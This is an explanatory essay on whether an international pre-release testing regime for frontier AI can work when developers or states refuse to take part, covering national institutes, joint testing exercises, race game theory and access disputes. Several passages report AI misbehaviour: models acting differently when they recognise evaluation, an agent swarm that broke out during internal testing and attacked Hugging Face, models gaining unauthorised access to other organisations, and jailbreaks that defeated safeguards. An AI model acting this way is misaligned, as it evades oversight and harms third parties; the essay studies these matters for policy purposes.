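# Can an international testing regime for AI work when some developers refuse to take part?

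## What a testing regime is and what exists so far

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company or state body that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A testing regime is a set of shared rules on which of these models are tested, who tests them, for what dangers, and what follows from the results. Many proposals for governing AI would set up such a regime between countries. Most centre on pre-release testing, in which someone other than the developer examines a model before the public can use it.

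No international body runs a testing regime for AI today. The existing arrangements are national institutes, voluntary promises, one regional law and a network in which some of the institutes compare methods. No government has power over every developer, so any international regime would have to operate despite refusers, meaning developers or states that can build relevant models but either stay outside the regime or withhold models from its testers. One hopeful argument is that few would refuse for long, because only members could examine their rivals' models (cross-testing). The strength of that incentive depends on what a test consists of and what testers can do with the result.

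### What testers look for, and how far in they get

Governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI worry about much the same dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva security-policy foundation GCSP, lists four: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI itself. Testers can measure hacking ability by giving a model break-in exercises in a sealed-off computer environment and counting how many it completes. They can't have anyone carry out a real weapons attack, so they check whether the model supplies knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks.

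US agencies have had an official definition of loss of control since October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it covers cases in which an AI agent (a model that plans and acts through software tools) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. These incidents originate with the AI, unlike ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The definition excludes cases in which a hacker tricked the agent into taking the actions.

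Testing for loss of control is harder than testing for hacking or weapons capabilities, because it has to establish what a model tends to do when nobody is directing it, rather than what it can do. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) worry about test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation, because the model may then behave better during the test than it otherwise would.

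How much a tester can learn also depends on access. At the shallow end, the tester types in questions and reads the answers, as any customer could. This misses a good deal: Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, cite earlier work finding it insufficient for many rigorous audits. A tester learns more from a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, since that version reveals what the model could do for someone who got past them. Deeper still is access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic has gone a different way with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside the company with access much like an employee's. (Accenture also has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's products, which is awkward for an independent examiner.)

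The consequences of a bad test result range from mild to severe. The mildest is publication, either in the tester's own report or in the "system card" that developers publish with a new model. A developer may also delay the release, train the model to decline certain requests, and have the tester try again. The most severe is a blocked release, which requires that someone other than the developer have the power to stop it. In the United States, nearly all consequences today are of the first two kinds, which leave the developer to decide whether to release the model.

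### Joining, complying and being safer

Joining a testing regime, complying with it and being made safer by it are different things, though people often talk about them as one. A developer joins by signing up. It complies by handing over the models it promised, on time and in a state that allows a proper test. The regime makes people safer only if the test can catch the danger and somebody acts on the results.

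NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment to fit the time available. Even five days would have been only a quarter of the 20 business days that an independent evaluation often needs at a minimum under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted. If success were measured by the number of signed agreements, this arrangement would still count as one. And even if every member of a testing regime complied fully, nobody would be protected from a model that was built by a developer that refused to take part and never submitted it for testing.

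### The national pieces

**The US centre.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and since the autumn of 2026 its name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older deals, which put "all five" major US labs in the scheme by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. (That count leaves out Meta.)

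The access is good, at least on paper, but the institution behind it is weak and has no permanent basis in law. An Associated Press investigation from November 2026, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that it had no permanent head, had a budget of $10 million a year, and no longer published its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institution's staff to report informally to a White House office. If a centre tests in private and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its findings ever changed a release.

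Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", a selected group that gets it ahead of the public. People usually describe this as 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum period of access. Biological weapons and loss of control are not considered in deciding which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

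The detailed framework was ready by its August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other countries can hardly copy or join the framework until they can read it.

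**The UK AI Security Institute.** Britain's institute has roughly eight times the budget of the US centre, based on the Associated Press figures, though Britain's AI industry is far smaller. It has led or co-led two of the three international exercises described below, and it built Inspect, a software platform that other institutes can use to run tests. It depends on developers' consent for access, as a loss of access in September 2026 showed.

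The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI testing. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models itself, demand the technical access it needs, and enforce that demand with market penalties. These powers cover models that a developer places on the European market. The law only recommends that developers bring in outside evaluators, as NPR noted, so a developer can meet its European duties mainly through its own testing unless the Commission decides to evaluate the model itself.

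**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of checks they promised: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own examiner. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories allowed that it might make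 sense to turn the steps into law one day, but for now a company that breaks its promise loses only some reputation, and only if somebody notices.

### The International Network and its joint exercises

All of these arrangements are national or regional. The closest thing to an international testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes have published three joint exercises.

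For the pilot, in the autumn of 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run, test or alter it, and nobody can recall it. The tests were public and harmless, and covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general questions in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were too easy for current models but used them anyway, because they wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same results.

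*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) reports that national teams got different scores when they tested the same model. On the mathematics test, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the US 96.4%, although both used the same worked examples in the prompt. The teams swapped code and logs and traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. Fixing both raised Singapore's score to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the US measured 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3, largely because the US team had put more work into its instructions and let the model reason step by step. This gap reflected a judgement about how hard to try to get the best performance from the model, rather than a software error. If the test had measured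 a dangerous capability and a treaty had set the limit at 80, the same model would have exceeded the limit in the US test but not in the UK's.

The second exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025, tested two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili and Telugu. The members translated over 6,000 prompts for it, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards held up slightly worse outside English, generally within 10 to 15% of the English results, and were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. The main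 results came from a single run per language, with few human reviewers, so the ranking of languages is less reliable than the general pattern.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents, and the United States did not take part. In one strand, led by Singapore, the institutes tested agents on about 1,500 tasks, in nine languages, that could lead them to commit fraud or leak sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a safe-behaviour rate of about 40% in English. The better of the two models reached about 57% in its best language, compared with as much as 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed between the two exercises, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The institutes also used AI models to grade the agents, but these disagreed with human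 graders in 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

In the other strand, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on public sets of hacking exercises while varying the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce per attempt made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment mattered more. The agents had run into software bugs on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The institutes noted that the agents could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the scores may understate what the models could do, which is a serious problem for a safety test because it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

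None of this could have stopped a release, because every model that the Network named was already on the internet for anyone to download. In the second and third exercises the institutes hid which model had earned which score, so a regulator or a customer could not have acted on the results. The members had agreed no threshold for danger and no duty to act if a model crossed one. They said openly in the full account of the agent exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), that understanding the methods came ahead of the test results. That was sensible, given the pilot. A developer that dislikes a foreign institute's finding will attack the method first, and its criticism will often be justified until the institutes measure in the same way.

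The Network has since moved further towards measurement. In December 2025 the members dropped "Safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which is for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. NIST (2026), the US centre's parent institute, said in February that the centre would use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint exercise after the one on agents.

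They also looked at who did what in the three exercises, and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation to the agent exercise, but no document records it running a model in any of the three. None records Canada running one either, so national wealth doesn't explain the difference. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Either way, membership so far has not guaranteed members their own access to a model, let alone to a rival's unreleased one.

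China is the major AI power missing from the Network's members. According to GCSP, a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia requires tests for extreme risks before release, and Chinese national standards take a similar approach. But members cannot see those tests through the Network, and China has not taken part in the joint exercises. In the multilingual exercise, Australia ran the independent check in Mandarin, and Canada translated and annotated the Cantonese.

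## Why no developer or country slows down alone

Nearly all of today's testing arrangements are voluntary, so they work only as far as developers and governments choose caution for themselves. The usual argument that nobody will choose it alone has three premises:

1. Testing and delay cost time.
2. A rival that skips them gains ground.
3. The harm from an untested model falls on everyone, not only on the developer that released it.

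Each of these is at least partly true, but none holds equally well for every kind of delay or every pair of rivals.

### What a delay costs, and who gains from it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that safety measures have "significant costs", according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The size of those costs depends on what a developer delays. If it holds back a finished model for testing, it loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model and building the next one. If it delays training, it may lose progress as well.

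Pausing one stage of development may slow a developer only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that postponing pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks while all other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. Barring every new model from AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Still, they suggest that a few weeks of pre-release testing would reduce a developer's sales much more than it would slow its progress, provided the developer could keep using the model internally.

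A delay of a few weeks matters most in the competition between American companies. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run.

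China is further behind, and part of its progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to put the capability gap at about seven months, and adds perhaps two months for the models that US labs keep to themselves. Chinese labs stay that close partly by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), buying training data after the price has dropped, and copying methods that others have proved. Without this help, the gap would be 13 or 14 months. So if American labs held each model for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on training would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

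The evidence behind those estimates is thin, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says early signs indicate that its new safeguards cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese labs will fall further behind whether or not a release is delayed, and delaying one will do less to hold them back.

Even a measured lead may not reassure anyone. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. If a country always prefers a larger lead, it will never consider its lead large enough to give some of it up for testing.

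*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the one well-known case of harm to others. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast may be wrong, but the incident shows that one developer's mistake can harm a company that had no say in it.

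Harm that falls on everyone also falls on the developer that caused it, so even a selfish developer has some reason to be careful. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the developer itself stands to lose, compared with what it gains by being less careful.

### The race as a game

Suppose two equally capable labs, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Each can either race or slow down and test its models properly. In a disaster, each lab would lose L, measured in the same units as the prize.

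- If both slow, each expects to get 5, and the chance of disaster is 5%.
- If both race, each still expects 5, but the chance of disaster is 20%.
- If only one races, it expects 9 and the other expects 1, and the chance of disaster is 15%.

The numbers are invented. They serve to show how A's best choice changes with L.

If B slows, A expects 9 from racing instead of 5 from slowing, a gain of 4. But racing also raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which adds an average loss of 0.10 × L. A therefore does better by racing if 0.10 × L is less than 4, which means L is below 40.

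If B races, A again gains 4 by racing (5 instead of 1), but adds only five percentage points of risk, because B's racing has already created most of the danger. Racing is the better choice for A when 0.05 × L is less than 4, that is, when L is below 80.

Subtracting the average cost of disaster from A's expected share gives these results for three values of L:

| What the labs do | A's result, L = 20 | A's result, L = 60 | A's result, L = 100 |
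|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A races, B slows | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| A slows, B races | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Both race | 1 | −7 | −15 |

When L is below 40, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. At L = 20, they both race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the labs play only once, a promise to slow down is worthless, because each gains by breaking it.

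When L is between 40 and 80, A does best by matching B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both labs slowing and both labs racing are stable outcomes, so two labs that would each prefer restraint may still race because neither trusts the other. A should slow if it believes the chance that B will slow is above 80/L − 1, which is 60% at L = 50 and one third at L = 60. In this range, a good inspection could be enough without a penalty, because it can give A confidence that B is slowing.

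When L is above 80, A should slow even if it's certain that B will race.

So people disagree over whether AI is a race that nobody can leave partly because they disagree over how large L is. *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, argues that accelerating is the dominant strategy however strongly executives believe in the risks. In the example, that is true only when L is below 40. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes competition between countries as closer to a stag hunt, in which part of the reward for cooperating is avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the threat from the other side. In a mathematical model from the research organisation RAND, the choice to accelerate depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Two governments with the same evidence could therefore be playing different games if they judge those benefits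 and risks differently.

The amount of risk each lab adds is in dispute, as L is. Suppose that a single reckless lab brings nearly all the danger, so that the chance of disaster is 19% when one lab races and 20% when both do. If B raced, A would slow only if L were above 400, because slowing would cut the risk by just one percentage point. If B slowed, A would slow too once L passed about 29. Between those two values the labs are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to slow only if the other does. The more damage one careless developer can do by itself, the more a joint slowdown depends on trust.

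The decision to race also depends on whose losses count. A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, and each lab in the example expects to win only 5. L can reach 40 only if the people in charge also count the harm to themselves and to everyone else. The Exame column calls harm to third parties an externality, and it is one reason to expect companies to race in cases where their own countries would be better off if they didn't.

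### Would restraint be rational for the United States and China?

Governments answer for their citizens as well as their companies, so they have reason to set L higher. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

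In the worked example, both sides are better off if both slow down, whatever the value of L. But mutual restraint is stable only when L is above 40, and up to 80 it also requires each side to be confident that the other will hold back. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) likewise states that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which don't require the two countries to trust each other.

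Other writers also think a state might hold back for selfish reasons. *The Selfish Moratorium* rejects the common view that a pause simply lets the other side win. An essay in Lawfare argues that the closer a race for a powerful military technology becomes, the more sense a truce makes.

One objection is that the prize could be larger than assumed here. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when they know that catastrophe is likely, because everyone would suffer the catastrophe but only the winner would gain supremacy, and because the alternative to racing is certain defeat. A larger prize strengthens the incentive to break an agreement. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 49 instead of 9, a lab would gain by doing so for any L up to 440. Below 80 the labs would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 80 and 440 each would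 want to race if the other slowed and to slow if the other raced, so mutual restraint still wouldn't be stable. Fear of defeat makes it harder to slow down alone, but it doesn't give either side a reason to break a working agreement, since neither is defeated while both keep it. The Lowy argument is therefore strongest if one side can turn a short lead into lasting dominance.

The two countries aren't equal, which is also a problem for Martin and Kelly's thesis. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Slowing by the same amount would be neutral between two equal labs, but if he's right, it isn't neutral between the United States and China because it preserves the American lead. Dodge and Hochberg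 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Their argument starts from how much AI can add to a state's power, which is also why states want it.

The most practical objection is that neither side could check on the other. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that with China "we don’t have trust and we can’t verify". An analysis from Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, finds that the US government prefers to shield its industry from regulation and that China can't accept a rule that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This challenges the second half of Martin and Kelly's case, because verification may be technically possible and still not happen. At L = 50, a government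 should race if it thinks the other side is less than 60% likely to show restraint.

### September 2026

The autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of these ideas. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Washington think tank IFP. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower growth in what models can do. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. It also ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, but the other two required the cooperation of other developers and governments.

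The leaders of rival companies agreed within days. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said his company didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The newsletter writer Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal.

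The governments were much less receptive. Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks said that China had "already rejected" the idea. Alberto reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Some in Beijing were friendlier, including the former ambassador Cui Tiankai, who told a defence conference that the two countries should build up their dialogue. When Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) pointed out that neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement.

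The companies then did a little of what they had called for. OpenAI postponed its stock-market flotation for the year while it worked on safety, but Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Both kept releasing frontier models and said they had meant to slow down, not stop, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company would hold back new frontier releases until it got better at spotting misuse. It would also keep each new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work.

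Anthropic has therefore slowed down alone, though only a little. It chose to wait 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90. A company in a stag hunt might well behave like this, slowing down a little alone and offering to slow down more if the others do too. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence.

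A less flattering explanation is that a general slowdown suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everyone else. The September statements can't show which explanation is right, because a sincere company and a merely self-interested one would both ask for rules that bind their rivals.

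### If the danger is real, why not stop?

A lab that truly believes AI is dangerous can stop today without a treaty. Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay his company's IPO. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

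In terms of the game, Amodei is saying that the expected loss isn't large enough for Anthropic to stop alone. He relies heavily on his belief that careful builders can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei's other reason is that authoritarian states would get the technology first if companies like his stepped aside. This amounts to claiming that one lab's stopping would do little to reduce the danger. Someone who accepts that claim can believe L is very large and still keep going, as in the version of the example where slowing alone made sense only if L was above 400.

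Lifland disputes this. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, pausing first does little to reduce the danger directly, but it is useful because it may change what China expects.

Thus, when a company says competition leaves it no choice, "You are free to stop" is a fair answer. That answer doesn't prove the company's fears are fake, since a company can be sincerely afraid and still conclude that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

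### Where national rules end

A government can change the competition between companies on its own territory by making them all slow down together. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, distinguishes between regulating the use of AI at home and regulating its development worldwide, which people calling for AI regulation tend to confuse. Countries can and already do regulate how people use AI at home, but they have far less control over the development of more capable systems around the world.

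A state has the most control over AI sold and used within its borders, because it can fine the seller or the business customer. Even there, its control is incomplete. Chinese researchers use American models through foreign proxies, although American companies don't officially serve users in China and China hasn't approved any American model (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*).

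A country can't control AI training that takes place abroad. Its inspectors have no right to enter the foreign sites where the computers are, and banning sales of the finished model doesn't undo the training.

Internal use abroad is even harder to police, because a developer that sells nothing has no market access to lose. A foreign company could keep an untested model to itself and use it to write code, search for weaknesses in other people's software or build the next model. Agents that escaped the company's control could reach computers in any country through the internet, and governments there might not know the model existed.

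A ban on an open-weight model is hard to enforce because copies are already everywhere. A state can forbid companies to use the model, and large companies will mostly obey, but the state can't see what someone runs on a private machine. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, and that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. An American ban on these models would also disrupt the firms that use them, without removing any copies in other countries.

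These limits affect some states less than others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so a US law could end the race between them without anyone else's consent. The law would leave Chinese developers free to carry on, but ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead.

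## Who refuses, and how much each refusal matters

Chinese developers are the refusers that Washington worries about most, but an international regime could fail to test a model for at least six reasons:

- A developer declines to submit it. Anthropic seemed to do this to Britain in September 2026, until reports of a White House request suggested another explanation.
- The developer is willing, but its government tells it not to share the model.
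- A whole state stays out, and its developers stay out with it. China is outside the International Network, though absence alone doesn't prove that it refused.
- A member submits the models it releases but not the ones it keeps for internal use.
- A developer publishes an open-weight model without submitting it first. The US scheme lets any developer do this.
- A company or state builds the model in secret, so nobody knows to ask for it. There is no documented case, which is what one would expect whether or not such projects exist.

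### How Britain lost access and got some of it back

Anthropic had given the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

In June 2026, US officials found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report, says the government then barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for American AI companies. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch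 in advance.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the UK's testing institute out of pre-release testing. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, and some suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

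On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

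If the official was right, the policy also covered Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was probably following it when it kept the model from the institute. The test of Astra doesn't contradict this, because the British could have tested that model after the Americans but before its release. Formally, then, the dispute was about who tests first, but whoever tests second can miss the chance to test before release if the developer launches as soon as the Americans have finished.

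Access later resumed for at least one model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on the institute's tests of models before release. These included an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. The institute also tested a model that it identified only by the code name Derwent, without naming its developer.

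Britain lost access for a time, even though it had a well-funded institute and the developer had cooperated before. Stronger legal powers might not have helped, because even the European Commission's powers cover only the European market, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. A regime that signs up companies without their home governments could therefore lose access to the most capable models at short notice.

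It can also be hard to tell who is refusing. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of partners. But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. If both the company and the government can deny having made the decision to refuse, a foreign tester doesn't know which of them to persuade.

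### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-release testing doesn't cover a model that its developer never releases. The America First Policy Institute, an American advocacy think tank, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". Companies train new models constantly and use their best ones internally for months before anyone outside hears of them. The June export controls applied to Mythos 5 by name, so a foreign employee of Anthropic could have been barred from that model but free to use a better one that the government knew little about. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls.

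The UK's AISI raised the same problem in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments may learn late what the models can do. In August, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. Many of the letter's figures are the developers' own estimates.

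Companies' internal use of unreleased models may grow for safety as well as secrecy. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, which retells an Axios investigation, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fear their most advanced models may never be safe enough to release. If the companies use those models only internally, a regime that tests only before release will miss the models that most worry the people who built them. Such models can still accomplish a great deal inside the company. An unreleased version of Claude helped the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

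A model can also do harm before its release. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out during internal evaluations. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations. An outside test scheduled shortly before the public launch could easily have come too late to prevent any of these incidents.

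Developers can fairly reply that every model starts in internal use and that they can't send each experimental version to a foreign laboratory. The rules would have to define when internal use becomes serious enough to require a test, which could be when a model starts to do research on its successors or gets access to the internet. Another approach is to place evaluators inside the company, as Anthropic has agreed to do. Without some such measure, a developer could keep all its promises and still withhold its most dangerous model from testing.

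Undisclosed models are also targets for theft. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked, in a published list of questions, how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones. A state that stole them would have a secret project with no capability gap, without paying to train the model.

### Where Chinese developers stand

Chinese developers may test their models carefully under their country's own standards and still count as refusers, because foreign governments don't see the tests.

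Many of Chinese developers' best models are open-weight. The start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that it shook investors' confidence in the American lead. Publishing the weights is an odd form of refusal because the developer submits nothing in advance, but any government can then download the model and test it without asking. Khanna (2026), in a letter from Congress to the Commerce Department, mentions that the US and British institutes examined Kimi K3 together. By then the testers can only warn people, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train away the model's safeguards.

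The unpublished US testing framework appears to leave out Chinese models, as reports in August said, but the exemption is not limited to them. At a closed meeting on 4 August, US officials told American companies that the government would not require tests of Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. It says the framework covers only closed American models with leading hacking abilities, and that officials may review exempt models later if their abilities jump. By that account, closed Chinese models would also be exempt, as would the open-weight models that Meta and Nvidia develop.

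The exemption affects only who is asked to submit a model, which is voluntary anyway, and the government can still test any model it can download. But it means that releases nobody can undo get the least official scrutiny beforehand. The Standard suggests the likely motive was to help the United States compete with China.

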